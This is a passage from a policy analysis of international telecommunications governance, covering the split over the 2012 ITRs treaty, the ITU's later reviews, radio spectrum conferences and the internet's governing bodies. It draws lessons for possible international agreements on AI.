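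Richard Hill, a former ITU official, was more sympathetic to the text. ITU's own defence, in *Conference concludes in Dubai*, emphasised the 4.5 billion people who were not yet online. The treaty asks governments to encourage regional exchange points, where networks can exchange traffic locally instead of paying to send it through another continent. Those would be useful to many African countries, whatever the merits of the articles on security and spam.

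Mueller is right about the text, but he is too quick to dismiss worries about how governments would use it. When Russia signed, it declared that it regarded the internet as a new global telecommunications infrastructure and reserved the right to make public policy for it, including international policy. Pepper and Sharp took this as a sign that Russia might apply the treaty to the internet. The British and Americans had reason to worry, even if they exaggerated what the ITU could do.

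The United States and its allies also had little to lose by refusing, because the weak treaty offered them few benefits as well as few dangers. STL Partners could not see why they rejected a package from which they had removed most of what they disliked. But when a country gains almost nothing by signing, a small risk is enough to put it off, even without an irrational fear. Their refusal did not cancel Resolution 3, but it showed that a majority could not make rules for the internet and expect the minority to follow.

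Existing views and alliances explain the core of each camp, and bad procedure probably added a few countries to the 55 that did not sign. Exaggerated fear made some objections sound more urgent than the treaty text justified. These factors would all have mattered less if countries had had more to lose by staying out.

### Life on the Pareto frontier

Many theories of international cooperation begin with a market failure, in which an agreement would benefit every state but states lack the information or institutions to reach it. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that in global communications, states were already on the Pareto frontier, meaning outcomes where no state can gain without another losing. They disagreed about which point on it to choose.

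Travellers would benefit if every country used the same plug socket, and it hardly matters which design. But each government would like the others to pay for the rewiring, and more research into sockets would not settle that disagreement. Krasner argued that the outcome of such disputes depends on the interests and relative power of the states involved. He used this to explain why arrangements differed across broadcasting, telephony, radio frequencies and satellite observation, some of which had no common rules.

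Suppose, for illustration, that two blocs are choosing between two rules. If both adopt the same rule, the bloc that prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they fail to agree, each gets *d*.

When *d* is below 1, both blocs prefer either rule to no rule. They may still argue for years because each wants the payoff of 3, but neither will abandon the talks permanently.

When *d* is 1.5, the losing bloc does better by refusing, because the rule gives it only 1. It needs a transfer of at least 0.5 to agree. The winning bloc gains 1.5 from an agreement (3 minus 1.5), so it will transfer up to that amount. Any transfer between 0.5 and 1.5 makes a deal possible. The transfer could be money, technical help or a concession on another subject.

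When *d* is 2.5, the losing bloc needs 1.5 in compensation to accept a common rule, but the winning bloc will give up no more than 0.5, so they split. They split whenever *d* is above 2, because going their own ways then gives them more in total (2*d*) than the 4 they would share under a common rule.

| No-agreement payoff (*d*) | Transfer the losing bloc needs | Most the winning bloc will pay | Result |
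|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 2.5 | Both accept either rule |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Agreement with a transfer |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Split |

Radio frequencies are a case of low *d*, because two countries transmitting on the same frequency near a border can ruin each other's signals. In February 2012, ten months before Dubai, 153 states signed the revised Radio Regulations, according to Satellite Markets' *153 countries Sign Treaty Governing Spectrum and Satellite orbits at WARC 2012* (2012).

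In Dubai, the value of having no new treaty, *d*, was high for the United States and much of Europe, because they could keep the 1988 treaty and their private contracts. Russia, the Arab states and the African states gave up clauses, a kind of transfer that brought the text much closer to what the refusing states wanted. These concessions were not enough, because the refusing states were already close to their preferred outcome without a new treaty.

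The two blocs can have different values of *d*. If one gets 2.5 without an agreement and the other only 0.5, the first can insist on its own rule and the second will still be better off accepting it. Such a gap might have produced a treaty on American terms, but the signatories did not need American consent either. They had the votes to adopt a text, and most of the disputed clauses were only requests that governments "endeavour" to do things they could already do at home.

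Governments also have a reason to exaggerate their *d* to get a better deal. Other delegations have to guess whether a threat to walk out is real, and some signatories in Dubai may have guessed wrong.

### Whose agreement matters

Political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* that governments with large domestic markets, which he calls great powers, have the real influence over international rules. When he developed the theory in the early 2000s, these were the United States and the European Union (Cato Unbound, *Globalization and Global Governance*, 2007). Companies that want to sell in a large market have to follow its rules, and they often find it simpler to follow them everywhere.

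Drezner expects effective common standards when the great powers agree and most other states are content. If the great powers agree but poorer countries object, they set the standards among themselves and press outsiders to comply, as rich countries did with controls on money laundering.

When the great powers disagree, the result depends on the other states. If each power has a group of allies, the powers produce rival standards, as happened with genetically modified food. If the other states are widely divided too, governments adopt sham standards, which are too vague or too hard to enforce to have any real effect.

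Dubai does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The United States and the European Union were on the same side, which suggests a club. But China also had a large market by 2012, and it was on the other side with many allies, which suggests rival standards, as does the existence of two versions of the treaty afterwards. Yet much of the disputed text in the new version was vague enough to count as a sham.

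This flexibility weakens the theory, because it is easy to choose the category after seeing the result. In a review of the book for the Internet Governance Project, *Drezner muffs Internet governance* (2007), Mueller thought the model worked in 75 to 80 per cent of cases but failed for internet governance. Even so, Drezner's emphasis on markets is a useful correction to counting signatures. The eighty-nine governments that signed the treaty could not make the largest internet companies or their home governments follow it.

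### When each side gains by cheating

In the problem Krasner describes, states have to choose a common rule. Once they have chosen, they usually have little reason to break it in secret, and a state that wanted a different rule may follow the chosen one even if it resents it. For example, a carrier that changed its country's dialling code without telling anyone would cut off its own customers.

Other agreements give each side a reason to cheat. Suppose two states promise to limit a weapon, and each gets 3 if both keep the promise and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 each instead of 3. This is the market failure that Krasner contrasted with communications. The agreement will collapse if neither state can check on the other, even if both sincerely want it.

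Inspections and penalties can make cheating less attractive than honesty. If a state loses 4 points when it is caught cheating, the chance of catching it has to be above 25 per cent before honesty is the better choice. Achieving that may require access to factories or computer systems that a government wants to keep secret, which can make verification harder to negotiate than the limit itself.

States at Dubai mostly disagreed about which rules to adopt. The main exception was telephone fraud, where people could profit from breaking the rules by diverting calls. Opponents of the spam article worried about what governments would do openly in the name of stopping spam, not that Russia would secretly fail to stop it. The conference therefore provides little evidence about whether rivals can agree on inspections, because inspections were not what divided them.

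AI agreements can involve both problems. Governments could benefit from a common form for reporting AI incidents even if each prefers its own design. But a government may gain by hiding an embarrassing accident instead of reporting it, and the others may have no way to find out.

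## What happened to the telecommunications treaty after the split?

The 2012 treaty took effect on 1 January 2015 for the states that had joined it. Pepper and Sharp had expected more states to join, which would have narrowed the split, but in 2026 governments were still arguing about whether having two versions of the treaty was a problem.

### Which version binds which states

Under Article 40 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a revised treaty binds an existing party only if that party accepts the revision. Under Article 30, two states that have both accepted the revision apply the new version to each other. If only one of them has accepted it, they apply the version they share. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it regards most of its rules as customary law, which binds states even without ratification.

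Suppose countries A and B have joined both treaties and C has joined only the 1988 one. A and B deal with each other under the 2012 text, but each deals with C under the 1988 text. A carrier in A that connects calls to B and C therefore works under both treaties.

The 1988 treaty covers more of the connections between countries than the signatures suggest. If all 89 signatories had joined the 2012 treaty and the other 55 states had kept the 1988 one, the new text would govern only 3,916 of the 10,296 pairs among those 144 countries, or 38 per cent, because it applies only where both sides have accepted it.

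The rule is awkward for duties that a government carries out at home. A state that has promised to act against spam owes this only to states that made the same promise, but its networks are very unlikely to filter spam differently depending on which version of the treaty the sender's state accepted. The choice of version makes little difference to payments. The 1988 text treats accounting rates as normal and the 2012 text recognises that most carriers have given them up, but both let carriers make special arrangements instead, so two carriers can sign the same commercial contract under either.

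### Three expert groups

The ITU reviews the treaty under Resolution 146 of the Plenipotentiary Conference. In 2016 the ITU Council, a smaller body of governments that oversees the ITU between those conferences, used the resolution to create an expert group open to every member state and company member. That group met four times in 2017 and 2018, according to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026). A second group met six times from 2019 to 2022, and a third, chaired by Selim of Egypt, met six times from 2023 to 2026.

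The third group was instructed to consider new trends, evidence of who still used the treaty, and whether its general principles were still relevant. Some members wanted to go through the text provision by provision. Others said this was outside the group's mandate, and some said the same about any discussion of revising the treaty. Canada had wanted delegates in Dubai to settle the scope of the talks first, and the expert group had trouble agreeing on its own scope for three years.

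Richard Hill, the former ITU official, wrote 23 of the 55 papers that the third group considered. Most of the rest came from Russia and its neighbours, a group of European states, the United States and a few African governments. Few of the 194 countries that the treaty concerns were taking an active part.

Some governments had changed their positions since Dubai. Armenia and Belarus did not sign in 2012, but both later wrote papers with Russia proposing a review of the treaty. Kenya, another non-signatory, joined Ghana, South Africa and Tanzania in a paper on new trends that might affect it. This gives some support to the idea that a few countries stayed out because the procedure was rushed, not because they opposed such a treaty. But the American and European papers on the final report stressed that members did not agree, and neither called for a new text.

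By the expert group's last meeting, in January 2026, members disagreed even about whether they had already approved their final report. Eight European governments wanted to send it on as a factual record of the lack of consensus. ITU's *Report of the Sixth Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026) records that the United States asked what the group had cost. Some members supported the request, while others thought money was a matter for the Council.

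The final report, dated 18 March 2026, found no consensus on the way forward and listed four options that members had suggested:

- suspend discussions, because there is no consensus on how to proceed
- suspend them until there is one
- convene another expert group to look for consensus
- call a new World Conference on International Telecommunications to revise, streamline or abolish the treaty

The last option could appeal to governments with opposite aims. Russia wanted a conference to add subjects to the treaty. In a September 2025 paper, Egypt also raised the possibility of a short conference, held alongside the ITU's standards assembly, to abolish the treaty or at least its substance (summarised in ITU's *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Expert Group*, 2025).

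### Did having two versions do any harm?

Supporters of a single treaty argued that having two versions made the treaty less effective and damaged the ITU's image. Both sides produced surveys on whether anyone used the treaty.

Eight European governments, including Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, reported in autumn 2024 that they had asked operators in their region and found none that used the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs). They also found no case in which having two versions of the treaty had caused the industry a problem.

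A year later, the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), a Russian-led organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet states, joined Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan in presenting the opposite result. Their survey covered government administrations as well as operators. Some operators cited the ITRs and related ITU technical recommendations in their commercial agreements, and others applied the treaty's provisions without citing them. Agreements between governments in the region also referred to the treaty.

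Both results may be true, since carriers in the two regions do business differently. But the governments and organisations that ran the surveys had already taken sides, and the ITU's final report gives no sample size, response rate or list of questions for either. The surveys can show that some operators in one region use the treaty and that the Europeans found none in theirs, but not how common its use is worldwide.

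The European survey may also have missed reliance that operators don't notice. Some members of the expert group pointed out that carriers depend on the treaty whenever they avoid the accounting-rate system, because the provision on special arrangements allows them to. An operator whose contracts never mention the ITRs could honestly answer that it does not use them. How much this matters depends on whether anyone would try to stop those contracts without the provision, and no member offered evidence that anyone would.

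Hill quotes a March 2008 statement that is awkward for the United States. It told an earlier ITU group that its carriers "regularly reference the ITRs" in agreements with foreign carriers, and that removing the treaty could disrupt services. In the passages Hill quotes, the United States also asks governments to weigh any change against the treaty's benefits, which is more cautious than the call for revision that Mueller attributed to it in the same month. Carriers may have stopped citing the treaty since 2008.

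None of this is evidence of practical harm. The RCC's survey is about use, and a carrier can use one version of the treaty without being harmed by the existence of another. The final report describes no failed connections or commercial disputes caused by the split. This is unsurprising because both texts are loose and carriers can rely on private contracts.

### The loss of a place to make rules

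The RCC's main complaint, in a statement annexed to the final report, was that some countries had stopped developing the ITRs while making new technology treaties within their own regional unions, which are closed to outsiders. A survey of operators would not detect this. According to the RCC, most developing countries have no such union, so they lose the one place where they could negotiate rules for new technology.

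EU law limits what members can charge one another's subscribers for roaming, so they lose little if the ITU never returns to the subject. Those rules don't protect a subscriber from Ghana. The governments of Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon, South Africa and Tanzania also wrote to the expert group about the difficulties that low-orbit satellite services were causing. A satellite operator can be hard for one small country to regulate alone.

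The RCC proposed a new conference for the states that wanted one. It argued that the Vienna Convention and the ITU's own rules let interested parties revise the treaty while the others kept the 1988 version. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since the Vienna Convention does allow some parties to change a treaty among themselves if they respect the rights of the rest. But a world conference also needs a decision by the Plenipotentiary Conference, where the uninterested states have votes.

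Even if it took place, such a conference would only partly answer the complaint. Developing states could agree with one another on emergency numbers or fraud, but they would still lack a forum in which the United States and the EU had to bargain with them.

The idea of a new conference had support outside the former Soviet Union. In April 2026 Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa asked the Council to recommend one to the governments meeting in Doha that November, according to the abstract of the ITU's *Review and revision of the ITRs in response to new trends* (2026). The RCC suggested that the host of the ITU's 2028 standards assembly could issue the invitation. Uzbekistan, which had written four papers with Russia for the expert group, then offered to host that assembly, in a letter listed among the ITU's *Information Documents* (2026).

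### How AI entered the dispute

Hill brought AI to the expert group in January 2024, with a paper on its use in international telecommunications services. Hill later proposed three clauses on AI for the 2012 treaty, as part of a replacement for a provision in its article on the international network:

- Governments would "endeavour to ensure" that AI systems used for the international network are transparent. People should be able to tell when AI has produced something, and developers should disclose training data and model designs.
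- Governments would ensure that the builders of these systems are accountable for what the systems produce.
- Governments would ensure that AI does not have "full autonomous control" of critical systems or infrastructure used for the network.

The clauses cover only AI used for the international network. They would apply to a system that reroutes traffic around a broken cable, but not to a model that helps someone design a pathogen. They are ambitious within that scope. Many companies regard their training data and model designs as trade secrets, and the draft does not explain what a builder's accountability would involve.

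Russia made a broader proposal in September 2025. It wanted future ITRs to cover AI, satellite constellations, internet calling and messaging services, security, and non-discriminatory access to international services. Security and access had helped to divide the Dubai conference. Supporters told the expert group that the treaty should keep up with technology while "safeguarding national sovereignty". Opponents answered that governments were already discussing AI elsewhere and that a static treaty was poorly suited to a fast-changing technology. Some members replied that governments could revise the treaty regularly, as they do the Radio Regulations.

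The following month, Hill (2025), in *Call for AI Red Lines*, tried to connect the clauses with the wider debate on AI safety. The paper cites the "Global Call for AI Red Lines", a September 2025 appeal by more than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced limits that no AI system may cross. Their examples include bans on AI systems that pose as humans, that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that people cannot shut down after losing control of them.

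Hill considers the proposed clauses consistent with these examples. They don't conflict, but they overlap only in part. The transparency clause resembles the ban on posing as a human, and the clause on autonomous control relates to the concern about losing control. None of Hill's clauses covers self-copying or self-improvement or requires an off switch, so a government could adopt all three without accepting most of the red lines.

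The expert group discussed the paper in January 2026. Some members backed it and wanted the final report to refer to it. They argued that AI is increasingly part of how networks route and manage traffic, so its governance affects more than one country. Others said the paper was outside the group's mandate and pointed out that the Global Call does not mention the ITRs.

The second group had a good argument against the red lines, which concern AI in general. The same argument is weaker against Hill's clauses, because the mandate expressly included new trends that might affect the treaty, and AI that runs telephone and data networks is surely one of them. The members did not need to settle this, because they "noted" the paper, which committed nobody to anything. The body of the final report lists AI among many subjects that some members wanted the treaty to cover, and the annex includes Hill's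 clauses as a personal statement.

Meanwhile, the ITU worked on AI without the treaty. In 2022, governments adopted Resolution 214 on AI in telecommunications. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) groups the resulting work under practical solutions, skills, and standards and policy. Some governments that opposed AI clauses in a treaty could accept this work because it did not require them to change their laws.

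### Doha, November 2026

The 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference closed in Doha on 27 November, after 19 days. Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal results, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. That is 88 per cent of the states present, compared with 62 per cent of eligible delegations in Dubai. The comparison makes Doha look more successful than it was, because a Plenipotentiary Conference's Final Acts mostly keep a shared organisation running, and a government gives up less by signing them than by accepting new telecommunications rules.

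Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reports that governments re-elected the ITU's American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, in 2026 with 164 of 173 votes. Russia failed to regain its seats on the Council and on the board that handles disputes over radio frequencies. It had lost both in 2022, ending the Council membership that the Soviet Union and then Russia had held since 1947. ComNews' *Агония в Дохе. Почему Россия проиграла борьбу за выборные должности в МСЭ* (2026), a commentary by the Russian outlet's chief editor, calls the result an "agony". The votes are a poor measure of opinion on the treaty, since governments may also have been reacting to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But they keep Russia, the leading advocate of revising the treaty, off the Council until at least 2030.

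Governments had come to Doha with opposing proposals on Resolution 146. Some wanted to reopen treaty negotiations, and others wanted to end the review. The Internet Society opposed new negotiations, citing the divisions of 2012.

The ITU has not made public how governments resolved the dispute. Its closing announcement did not explain this, as CircleID reported the next day, and only authorised users could open the provisional Final Acts. Governments probably did not call a new treaty conference, because that would have been among the most important decisions in Doha, and *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) does not include one in the priorities it lists. They may instead have created a fourth expert group, suspended the discussions or ended the review.

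Governments found it easier to agree on AI. They decided to expand the ITU's work on it, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). Gibson reports that they agreed to promote secure AI systems that work with one another, international standards and good practice for using AI in communications networks, and help for developing countries that need the skills to benefit from AI. These priorities do not include testing frontier models, reporting serious AI incidents or controlling chip sales.

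## Why did the same governments keep agreeing on radio spectrum?

On 15 December 2023, eleven years after the split over the telecommunications treaty, 151 states signed a revision of the Radio Regulations, again in Dubai. The signatories listed in ITU's *Minutes of the fifteenth and last plenary meeting* (2024) include the United States, China and Iran, as well as Russia and Ukraine, which were at war. The result was not unusual, since 153 states had signed the February 2012 revision.

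In a declaration printed in ITU's *World Radiocommunication Conference 2023 (WRC-23) Final Acts* (2024), the United States said that the changes would not bind it until it notified the ITU of its consent. In 2012, however, 55 governments would not even sign. The organisation and most of the members were the same, so the difference must lie in the subject, how governments negotiate about it, or both.

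### From the table to the register

The Radio Regulations contain a table that allocates each band of frequencies to one or more "services", such as broadcasting, mobile communications or satellite links. The table has a column for each of three regions. The first covers Europe, Africa, the former Soviet Union and much of the Middle East, the second covers the Americas, and the third covers the rest of Asia and the Pacific. A service can be primary or secondary in a band. A secondary service must not interfere with a primary one, and has no right to protection from interference by the primary one.

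Governments still decide who may transmit within their borders, but they need the ITU when their signals could interfere with another country's, as satellite signals often can. A government planning a satellite sends the technical details to the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, which checks them against the rules and publishes them. Other governments can then object that the satellite would interfere with their systems. The two sides negotiate, and may agree to change the signal, limit the hours of operation or tolerate some interference, as ITU's *Space Network System Online* explains.

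Once the government has the agreements it needs, the Bureau records the frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register. Slides by NTIA (2022), the agency that manages the American government's own spectrum, describe this as the final stage of coordination. Recording the frequencies gives them international recognition and protection from interference, because other countries must take them into account when they assign their own.

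The Radio Regulations Board handles requests for exceptions and disputes that the Bureau cannot settle. According to ITU, its twelve part-time members act independently and normally meet up to four times a year. Governments elect them at the Plenipotentiary Conference. The Board does rule against powerful countries. In a decision reported to the 2023 conference, it refused a Chinese request and told the Bureau to delete the frequencies recorded for the satellite network CHINASAT-D-163E, although it deferred the deletion in four bands until the end of the conference. According to ITU minutes, keeping the frequencies would have broken the rules on bringing satellites into use. China still signed the conference's Final Acts.

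A first-come, first-served register favours countries that already have satellites, so governments have also adopted a plan that reserves some satellite capacity for each country, even if it isn't ready to launch. The 2023 conference added seven states, including South Sudan, Georgia and Serbia, that had joined the ITU too late for the original plan. Russia had not agreed to the entries for North Macedonia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, but both countries used a procedure that let the conference approve the entries anyway.

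Governments revise the radio regulations at a World Radiocommunication Conference every three or four years, and each conference sets the agenda for the next. Between conferences, study groups of engineers from governments and companies work out whether different services can share a band, and a preparatory meeting turns the results into a short list of options. Delegates therefore know years in advance what they will be arguing about, whereas delegates to the ITRs conference never agreed on what it should cover.

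### Footnotes, blocs and the next conference

A country that wants an exception to the table can ask to be named in a footnote. In 2023, for example, governments gave mobile services primary status between 3,600 and 3,800 MHz throughout the region that includes Europe and Africa. Some countries outside Europe did not want this for the upper half of the band, and a footnote lets them keep the lower status there without rejecting anything else in the treaty.

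Other countries can object to a footnote, however, because radio waves cross borders. Algeria and Tunisia wanted to join a footnote opening another band to mobile networks. Italy, Spain and Morocco refused because they feared interference with their radar. Algeria and Tunisia offered to accept strict conditions but failed to persuade the other three, and declared that they reserved the right to use the band anyway.

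Türkiye found that its name had disappeared from a footnote after a meeting it had not been invited to. It protested in the plenary on the morning of 14 December and was back in the footnote that afternoon, according to ITU's *Minutes of the thirteenth plenary meeting* (2024). Nigeria and seven other states, including Türkiye, complained that some governments had blocked footnote requests without any technical reason. Even China failed to get a footnote it wanted for mobile networks between 6,425 and 7,025 MHz, because one country objected. China said the objection was hard to understand but accepted the result.

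The chair, Mohammed Al Ramsi of the United Arab Emirates, repeatedly advised disappointed countries to try again in 2027. Italy, Spain and Indonesia were among those that said they would. No chair could have given this advice in 2012, when governments were revising the ITRs for the first time in 24 years and had no date for the next attempt.

Regional blocs settle many positions before a conference begins. For example, the European Communications Office's *Report of the fourth week of the WRC-23* (2023) lists five conditions the European bloc had set for accepting mobile networks in the band around 6 GHz. One concerned satellites that use frequencies in that band to measure sea surface temperature, for which the Europeans wanted new protected frequencies elsewhere. They did not get these in 2023, but governments promised to study the question and put it on the agenda for 2027, and the Europeans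 accepted the deal on mobile networks. The World Meteorological Organization called the promised study a lifeline. A transfer like this can save an agreement that one side would otherwise refuse.

Bloc bargaining also caused some of the same resentment as in 2012. The heads of the regional groups privately chose which bands engineers should study for future mobile networks. Australia, speaking for eight countries including Canada, Germany and Britain, objected that nobody had been able to debate the choice properly at any level. Canada added that regional heads had no authority to decide for all member states. But these governments put their complaints in the minutes and did not try to bring down the treaty. They could stop there because the resolution only ordered studies, as Russia's delegate pointed out, and they would have another chance to oppose mobile networks in those bands in 2027.

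Agreement is also easier because the sides change from one band to the next. Morocco joined Italy and Spain against its neighbours over radar, while Britain, Türkiye and Azerbaijan all had doubts about the new bands for study. Companies within one country can also be on different sides. According to an FCC (2026) notice, American advisers could not agree on a proposal for the band between 4,400 and 4,800 MHz. Boeing and Lockheed Martin supported one version, and a group including AT&T, T-Mobile and Nokia supported another. The 2023 conference had more than 30 agenda items, according to ITU's *Report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2026), so a government that lost on one could need its opponent's help with another. At the ITRs conference, by contrast, most of the disputes that remained by the last night divided the same two camps.

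### Three conferences on one band

Governments have tried and failed since 2015 to agree on the band between 4,800 and 4,990 MHz. Many want it for 5G and similar mobile networks. Ships and aircraft also use it, including in international waters and airspace, and a mobile network near the coast can interfere with their signals. Governments disagree about how much a coastal state must protect those signals.

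In 2015 governments added footnote 5.441B, which opened the band to mobile networks in certain countries and limited how strong their signals could be out at sea. At 20 km from the coast, and up to an altitude of 19 km, the power flux density (the power arriving on each square metre) may not exceed −155 decibels relative to one watt per square metre in each megahertz, or about a third of a quadrillionth of a watt. In 2019 governments could not agree whether to keep the limit. They added more countries to the footnote and exempted eleven countries from the limit, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa.

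Engineers and officials had reduced the question to six options for the 2023 conference. China's *Proposals for the work of the conference* (2023) favoured abolishing the limit. China argued that ships and aircraft in international waters and airspace have no procedure for registering their use of this band, so they lack international recognition and cannot claim protection. It also noted the experts' consensus that no country has jurisdiction over spectrum there.

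The Europeans offered a weaker limit in return for ending the eleven countries' exemption, so that the limit would apply to everyone. For aircraft, they proposed −140 decibels at 22 km from the coast in most of the band. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, so this would have allowed signals about 32 times as strong as before. The Asia-Pacific group, which includes China, went to the conference without a common proposal, according to an APT summary.

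The American position is harder to establish. The United States' *Draft reply liaison statement to Working Party 5D* (2021) covered aeronautical and maritime systems in and around the band, but the minutes of the final debate record no American view. Canada supported the Europeans.

The conference kept both the old limit and the exemptions, so neither side got its way, and it decided to stop studying the question. France, speaking for the Europeans, said it regretted that the exemptions would remain. Nigeria then read out a statement in which 14 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Mexico and Kenya, called the limit unacceptable. They reserved the right to build networks in the band, citing "the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunications".

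Seven countries, including Nigeria and Kenya, also left the footnote, while 14 others joined, based on a comparison of the earlier list in China's proposal with the new one in the Caribbean Telecommunications Union's *WRC-23 outcome for Mobile service and IMT* (2024). The table allows mobile services in the band everywhere, and the limit applies only to countries in the footnote, so leaving was probably a way to use the band for 5G without the limit.

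As a result, some coastal states accept the limit, some are exempt and others say they will ignore it. Governments disagreed about this band as thoroughly as they had about the ITRs, but they confined the disagreement to one footnote, so it did not produce two versions of the entire treaty.

### Satellites, jamming and weak enforcement

The United States, Russia and China opposed each other more openly over large groups of satellites in low orbit, such as SpaceX's Starlink, which offers internet access almost anywhere. Breaking Defense reported that the American ambassador Steve Lang called the subject "contentious" and complained of a bias against these systems. Developing countries feared that American companies would use up the spectrum before developing countries could launch their own satellites. Iran and China had tried to block Starlink because it could help people avoid censorship.

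When Russia signed the Final Acts, it declared its "firm rejection" of low-orbit services in countries that had not authorised them. It called such services a violation of sovereignty and a threat to security. Russia also cited the article in the ITU's constitution that lets states cut off private communications they consider dangerous. The dispute over national control that divided governments in 2012 had now come up at a radio conference. The delegates postponed it by ordering studies of how to limit unauthorised terminals.

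Governments did agree on a practical step for another problem with the same satellites. Thousands of them together can disturb older satellites in higher orbits, even if each stays within its own limit. Governments with such systems are to meet regularly to make sure the combined interference stays acceptable, according to *International radio regulations refresh 2023 edition*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

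The rules are hard to enforce against a government that breaks them on purpose. The ITU cannot impose fines, and deleting a satellite's entry from the register removes its legal protection but does not switch it off. After Iran complained, the Board asked the United States and Norway, which had filed frequencies for Starlink, to have unauthorised terminals in Iran disabled, but many Iranians kept using the service. In 2024, after complaints from Sweden, France and others, the Board urged Russia to stop interfering with European satellites.

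Ukraine said in its declaration at the 2023 conference that transmissions from territory under Russian occupation were interfering with satellite beacons used in search and rescue. Accidental interference usually gives both sides a reason to fix the problem. A government that jams a signal deliberately wants the interference, so appealing to the shared benefits of clear frequencies is unlikely to change its mind.

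Some governments also bypass the table legally through Rule 4.4, which lets a state use frequencies in ways the table does not allow, provided it causes no harmful interference and claims no protection from interference by others. Russia complained that some countries were using this exception to avoid the normal restrictions on satellites. The conference kept the exception, but urged governments to respect its purpose and told the Bureau to make filings made under it easier to find.

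### Is it the design or the problem?

Governments may agree on radio mainly because interference would hurt all of them without an agreement. Common frequencies also make equipment cheaper. Botswana's delegate said that harmonisation had brought the country "global economies of scale", which matter to a large country with few people. These incentives might have kept governments cooperating even under much clumsier rules.

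The 2023 conference is a rough test of whether the procedure explains the agreements, because every dispute went through the same system of studies, blocs and footnotes. Governments agreed to manage the combined interference from low-orbit satellites, which could harm many of them. They could not agree on whether a satellite company needs a country's permission, a question that would remain even if the signals caused no interference. They also could not agree on 4,800–4,990 MHz, where a coastal state would have to restrict its own networks largely for the benefit of other countries' ships and aircraft. Agreement depended more on who would be harmed without a rule than on the procedure.

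Governments could also attach declarations to their signatures at the 2012 ITRs conference, and several did, but 55 still refused to sign because they lost little by going without a new treaty.

The design still matters, because even governments that gain little from failure need a way to divide a band and a fallback when they can't agree. Footnotes kept the dispute over 4,800–4,990 MHz from spreading to the rest of the text, and the prospect of another conference in 2027 made defeats easier to accept. It is impossible to say exactly how much each contributed. Governments set up the regular conferences partly because new radio technology keeps creating conflicts they need to settle.

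AI negotiators could copy the footnotes, technical studies and four-year cycle. These would probably help governments that already expected to be worse off without common rules, but would do much less to bring in a government that expected to lose nothing by staying out.

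## How did internet and cybercrime institutions fare after Dubai?

Most governments that refused to sign the 2012 treaty wanted to leave the internet to the bodies that already ran it. Those bodies still run it, and Russian and Chinese engineers still take part in them. But in 2024, many of the governments that had refused to sign in Dubai accepted a UN cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed.

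### Standards that nobody has to adopt

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that let computers exchange data. It has no government delegations. Anyone, including a ministry official, can join a mailing list and propose a change, but only as an individual. Working groups decide by "rough consensus", so a chair can go ahead despite a few objections if the group has seriously considered them. The resulting standards are voluntary, but companies adopt them because their equipment would otherwise have trouble exchanging data with everyone else's.

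Five regional registries distribute the numerical addresses that computers use online. Anyone can help write a registry's policies, and network operators agree by contract to follow them when they receive addresses. At ICANN, which coordinates domain names, governments advise the board through a committee, but the board can reject their advice.

In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei and its partners proposed "New IP", a replacement for the internet's basic protocol. They took it to the ITU instead of the IETF, arguing that the existing protocol would not cope with future uses such as holographic calls. The IETF replied that it saw no evidence that engineers couldn't adapt the current protocols. Critics also feared that the new design would help governments track or disconnect users. The ITU never adopted the proposal, even though only governments vote there.

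Sukumar and Basu (2024) note in *Back to the territorial state* that Chinese and Russian proposals for standards that would increase state control have not caught on in multistakeholder bodies either. Such a defeat is easy to accept because Huawei can still build what it likes for customers who want it, and it has kept contributing to the IETF.

These bodies can also fail for reasons unrelated to rival governments. AFRINIC, the African internet address registry, went about three years without a functioning board after a dispute with a member led to a long series of lawsuits.

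### How the United States gave up the root

The root zone is a file that directs computers to the operators of top-level domains such as .com, .ru and .ke. In 2012, ICANN checked each request to change the file, the US government agency NTIA authorised the change, and the American company Verisign made the edit. ICANN checked the requests, and did related work on addresses and protocol numbers, under a contract with NTIA.

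No other government had such a role, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* concluded that NTIA arguably had more influence over ICANN than other governments did. NTIA never used its role to remove a country's domain, but Russia and China had to trust that it never would. Trusting the United States became harder after 2013, when the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how widely it monitored the internet.

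In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its role to "the global Internet multistakeholder community". It ruled out any plan that would give the role to governments or an intergovernmental organisation. But Russia's communications minister, Nikolay Nikiforov, said that Russia would keep calling for a body such as the UN or the ITU to manage the internet's vital infrastructure, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

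ICANN submitted the community's plan in March 2016. Strickling, who led NTIA, told Congress that direct agreements would replace the government contract. In these agreements, the organisations that rely on the root functions specify how the operator must perform them. The operator is now Public Technical Identifiers, an affiliate of ICANN, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016).

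The plan also gave ICANN's community seven powers over the corporation, including the power to reject its budget or changes to its bylaws, and to remove one director or the entire board. Five groups hold these powers, including the address registries and the operators of country domains. Governments are only one of the five, so they can't use the powers alone.

The contract expired on 1 October 2016. On 20 October, NTIA stopped requiring Verisign to seek its approval for changes to the root file. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Strickling at the Internet Governance Forum Opening Session* (2016), Strickling said that the United States was now "on an equal footing with all other governments" at ICANN.

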